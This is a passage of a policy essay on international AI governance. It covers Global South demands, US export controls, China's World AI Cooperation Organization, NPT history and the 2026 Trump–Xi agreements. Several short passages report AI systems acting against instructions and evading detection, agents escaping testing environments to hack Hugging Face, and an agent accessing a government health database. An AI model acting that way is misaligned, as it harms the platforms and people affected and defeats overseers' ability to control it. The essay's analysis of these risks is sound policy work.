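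The essay is a polemic against American policy, and it dates Eisenhower's 1953 speech eight months too early. It does not name the two models. It illustrates who is at risk with examples such as an Indian hospital with a diagnostic model and a Nigerian finance company that builds on an American one, but it reports no hospital that lost a service. A few weeks without the two models probably did only modest harm.

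But the directive differed from the Diffusion Rule in two ways. As the essay describes it, the directive restricted people by nationality, so a researcher from an allied country such as Germany was as exposed as one from Nigeria. And a government can cut off foreign companies' access to a model in an American data center at once, whereas a country that has imported chips can keep using them until they wear out or become obsolete.

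No international body took part in either decision, which supports Belfield's argument that a published test would be better for most countries than one government's discretion. But the test would be better only if it replaced that discretion, and the NPT did not replace nuclear exporters' own licensing. If Washington also kept its licensing, a country could satisfy the new agency's inspectors and still be denied chips, which would make access harder than it is now.

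### Who writes the rules

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI will affect every state, so it "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape." South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa must have a stake in the rules. Dar told the Security Council that all would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, and that "a handful of companies or capitals" could not decide how to manage them.

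Complaints about concentration also come from outside the Global South. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said in the same debate that companies in only two countries hold most of the world's AI patents, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He concluded that governments should agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models, whereas Mottley and Lamola started with who would take part in the discussions.

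Two African governments connected their claim to their minerals. Lamola mentioned Africa's critical minerals and wanted more of them processed on the continent. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, linked AI infrastructure to minerals including cobalt, and said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide." In an unhappy precedent, Belgium based its claim to seats on the IAEA's Board on uranium from the Congo, which was then its colony.

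Minerals probably give the Congo less leverage over AI than uranium gave Belgium. The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports and then imposed quotas to raise the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries and chipmakers need little, so an export ban would hurt carmakers much sooner than Nvidia.

A copy of the IAEA, even with its reserved Board seats, would give most of these governments more say than they have today. Barbados and the Congo, for example, have no vote on what the US Commerce Department decides. The problem would be enforcement, because the IAEA's last resort is the Security Council, whose five veto-holders are the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The US or China would veto a case against one of its own developers.

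In a speech that also discussed AI, Nigeria demanded at least two permanent African seats on the UN Security Council, with the veto for as long as the veto exists. A new AI agency would add another dispute to the much older one over Africa's representation on the Council.

### Using AI or making it

Dependence is a separate objection from access, because a country can have plenty of AI and still rely on others for all of it. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the General Assembly that the Global South could not become merely "a destination for data centres" while others made the decisions. Developing countries should be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", he said. He also wanted attention to the water, energy and land that data centers use, since developing countries should not bear that burden while most of the gains go elsewhere.

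Malaysia also stood to lose from the Diffusion Rule's caps on chips. Its government can reasonably object both to the caps and to the data centers that the chips bring, but exporters could not resolve the second complaint by selling it more chips.

John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere." Belize has about 400,000 people and no prospect of a frontier AI developer. By itself, it could do little more than choose among suppliers, run open-weight models on its own servers and try to influence the rules.

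India wants countries to have the right to develop their own AI models. Its foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told the General Assembly on 26 September, "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", by which he meant developing its own models and deciding how to use them. According to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026), he argued that countries should choose which models to develop instead of following a single path. A year earlier, India had emphasised access to the benefits of AI, which a country can receive from someone else's model. It asked that these benefits be accessible to all in its statement to the Security Council, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025).

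There is a similar dispute over whether Article IV of the NPT covers enrichment plants. Like enrichment, training a frontier model is the step that makes a country independent and worries everyone else. If an AI treaty copied Article IV's wording, India would say that the right to peaceful use included training, and the United States would probably disagree.

A nuclear-style body would be more certain to aggravate this objection than the other three, because its basic offer is the use of a technology in return for limits on making it. O'Keefe's plan to lend countries access to AI would give Bangladesh much of what Rahman asked for, but India would get what Jaishankar said he did not want.

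### Nigeria and "paranoia"

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivered President Bola Tinubu's speech to the General Assembly on 24 September. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", the speech says (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). Jahangir and Hendrix describe this as resistance to what they call a "risk-first approach". Tinubu compares AI to a knife that can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's. He says people can use AI for war or to improve healthcare, education, agriculture and government, and that much of the anxiety about AI reflects distrust between people.

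The knife comparison does not fit well with what the Security Council had discussed the day before. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A knife cannot act on its own, and the speech does not address the risk that AI systems might.

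Nigeria's argument about the harm of waiting is much stronger. It has roughly four doctors for every 10,000 people, so a delay in a useful medical tool does more harm there than in a country with ten times as many. Other Nigerian officials make the same case in terms of inclusion. Kashifu Inuwa, who heads the government's information technology agency, said that AI must expand what people can do and not deepen inequality, according to Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026). Nigeria told the General Assembly in 2025 that AI must stand for "Africa Included," according to a summary by the United Nations (2025).

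How much a nuclear-style agency would hinder Nigeria depends on what it regulates. Belfield's threshold would cover only the largest training runs, so a clinic in Lagos that uses an existing model would not be inspected. But control lists tend to grow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's extension to dual-use goods in 1992 was sensible, but it meant that a factory buying an advanced machine tool could need a license. Nigeria's concern that controls will expand therefore has some precedent, though no proposal would restrict the uses that the speech lists.

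### What came out of Geneva

The UN has already given every state a place to discuss AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all members, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released its preliminary report there.

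Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, increased harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. These harms come from AI that people already use. Hickok and colleagues work at an advocacy group that had proposed an international panel to the UN, so they may be inclined to view the new bodies favorably.

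At the meeting, Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI, a global network for building AI capacity, a child safety pledge and an initiative on environmental transparency. The fund and the network are an indirect but fair guide to what developing countries had been asking for, since a secretary-general rarely proposes a fund that the recipients have not requested. In February he had set a target of $3 billion for such a fund, which is a large sum for training civil servants and engineers in poor countries but less than the cost of any one of the largest data centers.

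States' later remarks suggest they valued the meeting but had not yet received much from it. Dar welcomed the Dialogue and asked for open forums with universal participation under the UN. Suminwa backed the Dialogue and the capacity-building fund, which Jahangir and Hendrix still called "proposed" in late September.

The Dialogue meets the demand for a seat better than any other forum, but it has no power over developers or exporters. Rich countries have more to offer outside it, and poorer countries know this. A training fund also would not address the June directive, because well-trained engineers in Kinshasa would lose access to an American model on the same day as everyone else. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

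### Where these governments disagree

Nobody speaks for the whole Global South on AI, and the September speeches contain no single demand like the one that became Article IV of the NPT.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the Assembly that "it is long overdue now to establish a common international legal framework for AI" and urged countries to move faster toward a UN convention. Türkiye belongs to NATO and fits awkwardly in the Global South, but Erdoğan has complained for years about the five permanent members of the Security Council, so a convention negotiated by all UN members would suit him. The United States and China could stay out of it, just as every nuclear-armed country has stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty, and without them the convention would govern almost no frontier AI.

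Argentina wants nearly the opposite. President Javier Milei said that government control of AI innovation meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create." He offered AI companies limited liability, tax incentives and a promise not to regulate preemptively. Argentina abstained when the General Assembly voted on the NPT in 1968 because the treaty treated countries unequally. Milei, however, would presumably dislike even an AI treaty that treated every country alike, because it would still regulate AI.

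Other governments lean toward different patrons or projects. Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up this year. Saudi Arabia, which can afford chips and has obtained them from Washington, advertised its own network of capacity-building centers. South Africa and Kenya signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for testing frontier models, and South Africa's minister was also among those most insistent that Africa have a role in setting the rules. These positions are compatible, since a government can want strict tests and also want to help write them.

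India matters most because it could change sides. Jaishankar chaired a meeting of Global South ministers that week, which Hindustan Times reported under the headline *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026), and said AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South. Meanwhile, the Indian government is paying local companies to train models in Indian languages, and it has the engineers to go further. He claims the right for every nation, but few besides India could use it soon.

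In 2008, India accepted an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules without insisting that Bangladesh get one too. An AI agency might likewise win India over by admitting it to the upper tier, which would leave the remaining critics without their most capable member. Pakistan, which never got such an exemption, would be unlikely to accept this arrangement.

### The least protected

One reply to all these objections is that poorer states may need controls on AI more than anyone. If AI makes it easier to break into computer networks or design a pathogen, the countries with the fewest defenses will suffer most. On this view, a government that resists controls because they are unequal gives up protection it cannot provide for itself.

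Some governments in the Global South accept much of this. On 23 November Barbados and Guterres were to host a special summit on AI safety, aimed at closing the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Briceño said that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. Bengio made the same argument to the Security Council, listing catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats that no country could contain alone.

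Recent incidents lend the argument some support. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel found that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia has a well-funded cybersecurity agency, and many other governments would have been less likely to notice. Poorer countries were vulnerable to hacking even before AI. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and in 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals attacked its ministries' computers.

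The biological risks of AI may be worse for low-income countries. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in those countries had received a dose. If someone used AI to make a dangerous pathogen, the same countries would probably wait longest for a vaccine again.

This is a good argument for some controls, but not for every kind. Bangladesh would be safer if OpenAI had to test its agents properly and report when they escaped. Stopping Bangladesh from buying chips would not protect it from those agents. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons benefited from restricting one another, since they often feared a neighbor's bomb. But the AI dangers a poor country faces come mostly from companies far away and from anyone who has a copy of a capable model. The reply therefore favors inspecting the leading developers, whereas the NPT requires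 inspections only of states without the weapons.

Copied models are a harder problem, because a criminal group that can download a model that finds security holes doesn't need to train one. Protecting poorer countries from such groups would mean stopping developers from publishing the weights of some models, but free models are also these countries' best answer to their complaint about dependence. A government could not fully satisfy both concerns.

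The conflict is smaller for some abilities than for others. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A developer could keep a model from helping with pathogens with little effect on hospitals in Lagos. Hacking is different, because a model that can find a flaw in a ministry's network can also help the ministry repair it, and a country with few security engineers needs that help most.

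## What do the United States and China say about who may develop frontier AI?

The AI dangers that poorer countries face come mostly from companies in the United States and China, so a limit on frontier AI would achieve little unless both governments accepted it. The two countries also have most of the world's AI compute.

Neither the United States nor China has published a rule about who may develop frontier AI, and neither has offered to limit its own development. The US position is visible mostly in its export restrictions, and China's in its statements to developing countries.

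### Winning the race

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It opens with Trump's statement that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The plan's reasoning is that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the most, economically and militarily.

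The administration therefore wants other countries to use American AI. It offers chips, models and software as a package to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", partly so that they don't buy from China instead. The plan doesn't forbid them to build their own frontier models, and it encourages American developers to publish open-weight models, which others can build on. But it describes other countries almost entirely as customers, the role that Malaysia's foreign minister rejected at the General Assembly.

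American companies don't need permission to train a frontier model. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Belfield's and O'Keefe's plans both start from binding national regulation, which they would require of every other country but which the United States lacks, apart from some state laws.

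Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He also argued that heavy regulation encourages centralization, and he listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among what he called ideological fixations that endanger progress (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). Trump again opposed global rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 (EconoTimes 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

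Equal treatment would not answer this objection, because an agency with one rule for every country would still give international officials authority over American companies' next models. The administration is more willing to cooperate in groups it leads. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. After a second meeting in June 2026, Pax Silica's non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan.

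### Keeping China behind

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department began to require a license for sending China the best AI chips or the machines for making them, and its policy was normally to refuse. Commerce's official reason was narrower than Sullivan's. It said that China used such chips to modernize its military, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to monitor its own citizens. But the same chips can be used to simulate warheads or train chatbots, so the controls could not block military uses without also hindering civilian ones.

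The first limit depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data with one another. Nvidia slowed that connection in a chip it sold to China, the H800, which DeepSeek later used to train its V3 model. Commerce restricted the H800 too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 Commerce added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly.

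Trump then changed course several times. In April 2025 his administration required a license for Nvidia's H20 chip, which amounted to a ban. In July it decided to allow sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump approved the much stronger H200 and raised the government's share to 25 percent. Washington tightened the controls again just before he met Xi Jinping in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

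These reversals mostly reflected disagreement among American officials about how to keep China behind, rather than about whether it should have frontier AI. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended the H20 sales by saying that China was not getting America's best chips and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." The H200 fits this explanation less well, because companies had trained frontier models on similar chips. By then Trump also wanted a trade truce with China and revenue from the chip sales.

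Nuclear export rules let a country without nuclear weapons buy a reactor once it opens all its plants to inspectors, but Washington has never offered China the best American chips in exchange for inspections. China can only bargain for them or make its own. Chinese commentators predict that more curbs will push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Progress has been slow so far, and Huawei still produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

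### The distillation dispute

A company that cannot buy enough compute can make do with less if it learns from another company's model, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described this as the core of the companies' development strategy, and said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model was misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired this way.

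The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object that the Chinese companies evaded the American developers' geographic restrictions and broke their terms of use. They also object that this lets Chinese developers build a frontier model faster and more cheaply, "threatening U.S. technological leadership."

At least one detail of the accusation is odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, though they do not say so. The general accusation could still be right, since the American companies can see who is sending them millions of requests.

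China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that distillation is a normal and neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry saw the accusation as more evidence that the United States wants a "computing power monopoly", and it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

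The two governments mostly do not address each other's arguments. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation, which the American agencies had not condemned, and in Xinhua's account it did not answer the charge that the companies got around access restrictions. Still, many foreigners will have some sympathy for the ministry's complaint about double standards, because American developers trained their own models on a great deal of text without the writers' consent.

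The dispute over distillation would be hard to settle in an AI treaty. Under Article I of the NPT, the weapons powers promise not to help other states build a bomb. But an American company that sells a good model to the public helps its Chinese competitors whether it wants to or not, because they can train their own models on its outputs. A treaty that counted this as proliferation would forbid what China regards as ordinary learning, while one that didn't would leave a large loophole in any limit on chips.

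### AI as a public good

Three days after the American plan appeared, China released its own. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". In economics, a public good, such as a lighthouse, is something people can use without using it up and can't easily be kept from using. Open-weight models come close to meeting this definition, but advanced chips are far from it. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

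The phrase is more about relations between states than between a state and its citizens. Since 2023, companies in China have had to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, and the leading American chatbots are not available there. China says no country should be able to keep AI from another. Pakistan's foreign minister made a similar point about gatekeeping, and countries that share this concern are a natural audience for Beijing.

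Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in the state-run *Guangming Daily* in September 2026 that a few rich countries and large companies control the algorithms, computing power and data, collect data from developing countries, and keep the profits. He also criticized exclusive technology blocs that split up global supply chains. His article was a scholar's commentary, though ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) presents it as a demand by Beijing.

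Liao suggests borrowing from the nuclear nonproliferation system, but only to monitor AI misuse and share information about it. He worries about criminals and terrorists who use open models for cyberattacks or to make dangerous materials. He asks regulators not to define "national security" so broadly that it restricts other countries' right to develop. Under this version of nonproliferation, no state would be a have-not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want the United States to win, also apply the term "nonproliferation" mainly to rogue actors. This is one of the few points on which prominent writers in both countries agree.

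China's attack on monopolies also serves its own interest, because it is the main target of the American controls. China has restricted exports too, requiring licenses for several rare earths since April 2025, and the White House raised the resulting shortages at the September 2026 summit, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

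Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. AsiaOne lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The United States, Canada and the countries of Western Europe did not sign.

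Eight more countries signed at the end of that month, bringing the total to 37. They were Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Joining does not mean siding with China on everything. Kazakhstan, for example, had joined Pax Silica only three weeks before signing in Shanghai.

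According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the members agreed that the organization is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits," and aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction." RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists more specific objectives, including widening access to AI technologies and services and promoting safe and ethical AI.

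The ministry's summary contains no limits on who may develop AI or how far, no inspections and no penalties. The full agreement is unlikely to have any either, since a limit on development would contradict what China has been promising. The founders have therefore copied the IAEA's role in spreading technology but not its role in checking how people use it.

This appeals to many governments. Tanner and colleagues report that in the UN's consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Xi described the organization as China's answer to the call of the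 Global South.

What members will receive is less clear. Liao mentions Xi's pledge of 5,000 AI training places over five years, or 1,000 a year for all developing countries. Of the 37 members, only China has companies near the frontier, so the agreement could produce one supplier and 36 customers even without a two-tier rule.

### The plan Moscow refused

The United States once proposed much stricter international control of nuclear technology than anyone in power now proposes for AI. In March 1946, a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that ordinary inspections would not stop nuclear weapons from spreading. According to *The failed plan to centralize the nukes*, they wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onward. Once these controls were in place, the United States would give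 up its bombs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN that June. Baruch added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. Twelve days later, the United States exploded a bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

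The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to end its bomb program and open its territory while the United States still had weapons, and even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build them again. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* attributes the Soviet refusal to fear of losing the chance to get the bomb. That fits the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the period from 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also blame the growing Cold War, secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics.

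A better offer might not have worked either. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and it is hard to imagine him giving it up for any American promise.

### The treaty both superpowers wrote

On paper, the Baruch Plan was fairer than the NPT. It would have left no country with nuclear weapons, whereas the NPT lets five countries keep theirs and only obliges them to negotiate disarmament. Yet the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and later helped write the NPT.

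By the 1960s it had its own bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected nuclear weapons to spread and formed a tacit partnership to limit this, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Serious negotiations began in 1965 in Geneva, where the two countries jointly chaired the disarmament committee. They disagreed mainly over West Germany, because Moscow wanted to be sure that NATO would never give the Germans a share in controlling American weapons. Once they had settled that, they submitted identical drafts in August 1967, with the article on inspections still blank.

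The 1967 drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries without the bomb pressed for an obligation, and the superpowers added Article VI in their next draft, in January 1968. The superpowers had already agreed on the ban on spreading nuclear weapons, which may help explain why it is so much more exact than the disarmament promise.

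According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping further proliferation. Mutual vulnerability did not require equal arsenals. In 1967 the United States had more than three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had enough to destroy American cities. Washington could therefore no longer hope to keep it from being a nuclear power, and a treaty limiting nuclear weapons to the countries that already had them no longer threatened Moscow.

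### How China joined the haves

China had exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, so it qualified from the start as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, but it refused to join. The Chinese press called the treaty a fraud that the two superpowers had devised to protect their monopoly, and for two decades Beijing criticized it as discriminatory. The People's Republic had taken no part in the negotiations. Taiwan's government, which still held China's seat at the UN, signed the treaty.

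Beijing took over China's UN seat in 1971, with a veto in the Security Council, and joined the IAEA in 1984. In August 1991 Premier Li Peng announced that China would join the NPT, which it did in March 1992. Scholars usually give several reasons: France had announced that it would join, inspectors had just found Iraq's secret weapons program, other governments were complaining about Chinese nuclear exports, and China wanted to end its isolation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

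The text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not change between 1968 and 1992, when China joined. China could have joined as a recognized nuclear-weapon state in 1968, so its objection to the treaty's discrimination was not simply that it was on the losing side. A better explanation for its change of position is that in 1968 China was weak and two hostile powers had written the treaty without it, while by 1992 it had missiles that could reach the United States and staying out was hurting its interests. Joining required few concessions, since China kept all its weapons and went on testing them until 1996.

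When China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty's other critics lost a powerful ally. Six years later, Jaswant Singh defended India's nuclear tests partly by pointing to China's privileged status.

### Would the two powers write an AI treaty together?

China's history with the NPT fits the argument of Boudreaux and colleagues, who expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what each would gain from collective restraint. By that standard, 2026 looks more like 1946 than 1968. China has capable models, but it depends on computing power that the United States is trying to limit, and the US government has announced that its goal is dominance. If the two countries agreed today to stop at present levels of compute, China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States.

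The comparison with 1946 is imperfect, however. The United States, which led in nuclear technology, proposed international control that year, and the Soviet Union refused it. Today the United States leads in AI and rejects international control. China has founded an organization, but it apparently has no such controls, so there seems to be no comparable plan for China to accept or refuse.

The United States also has less reason to accept a limit than it had in 1968. No American embargo could stop the Soviet Union from building more bombs, so the choice was between a treaty and an open-ended race that neither side could win. An embargo can still slow China's AI, and as long as officials in Washington think they can stay ahead by withholding chips, they would see a treaty as giving up their advantage.

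Much depends on whether being second in AI is dangerous. In late 2025 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. If AI's military and economic value rises gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn think, China can live with such a gap, much as the Soviet Union lived with having fewer warheads. China may then already be close to secure, and the conditions for a joint treaty are better than the hostile language suggests. But if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting lead, a few months could be decisive, and neither country could safely accept second place. Nobody knows which is true, and the American and Chinese governments may not believe the same thing.

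Moscow and Washington also shared a worry in the 1960s that other countries would get the bomb. Today's equivalent worry about AI is probably that terrorists and criminals will get dangerous abilities, as Liao suggests. An agreement to prevent this would leave the United States and China free to develop what they liked. But it would probably require limits on open-weight models, and those models are the closest thing China has to the public good it promises.

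Neither the United States nor China has proposed a treaty that would restrict every state except the two of them, though it would suit both in one respect, since they would give up little. It would be particularly awkward for China, which has told 36 partners that it opposes monopolies. But China's accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 shows that such a position can change.

### What the presidents agreed in 2026

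Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments described these commitments in writing in nearly the same terms.

The United States and China used different terms for the technology. According to The Korea Times, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Trump dislikes because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions no such agreement and refers throughout to AI. The difference could matter one day because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems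 far beyond human ability, while American officials now use it for AI in general. A limit on "super intelligence" might therefore cover almost everything or nothing that exists. The NPT could divide states clearly because its drafters defined exactly what a nuclear-weapon state was.

It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese platform the way they broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, it would be unclear whether Washington had to notify Beijing. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the 1963 agreement on that hotline was detailed enough to specify the cable route in an annex.

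CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The Washington-Moscow hotline gives their view some support, since it came five years before the superpowers finished the NPT. But it followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments much more than anything in AI has so far.

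The two presidents went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance. It also reports that Trump spoke of their strong interest in superintelligence without defining it. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

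Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was much narrower, but it named a particular decision. The meaning of the new agreement depends on what Bessent meant by "involved". An officer who approves a machine-generated list of targets without time to check it is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

The leaders did not announce an agreement on who may develop frontier AI, or on the two closest disputes, chips and distillation. Xinhua's list of the September results includes tariffs, narcotics and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but neither of those disputes. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that in November the latest American chip restrictions caused friction before the talks began. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told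 Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might start with something easy to build trust.

The presidents' approach is sensible for a summit, but an incident channel does nothing to make China more secure about its place in AI. They have so far left the American export controls that make it insecure out of their talks.

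## Why could these disputes sink a single body for nuclear, biological and AI risks?

Trump and Xi could leave chips out of a summit, but a treaty body could not avoid them for long, because someone would have to write its rules on who may buy them. A combined institution would take on that dispute along with the old ones over disarmament and uranium enrichment, and a lesser-known dispute over biology that is nearly as old as the nuclear ones.

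### Who has proposed a combined body?

The idea of one body for several kinds of weapons goes back to the UN's first weeks. In January 1946 the General Assembly, in its first resolution, asked the new Atomic Energy Commission how to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction." When Baruch presented the American plan that June, he said that people who learned to control the atom could "learn the rest of the alphabet too." Guerreschi's *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* uses the Baruch Plan as a model for AI and takes it to mean that the authority would eventually have controlled biological and chemical weapons. That reading is a little generous, since Baruch was expressing a hope, and the commission never moved beyond atomic energy.

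There are few recent proposals, and most call for advisers or a declaration rather than an agency with inspectors. According to Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), a report called *Future Proof* recommended a global treaty on risks to humanity's future, which could at least draw more attention to those risks. The International Environment Forum has published a proposal for a permanent technical advisory body on global catastrophic risks. *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks* proposes a panel of governments, but its author knew of nobody working to set one up.

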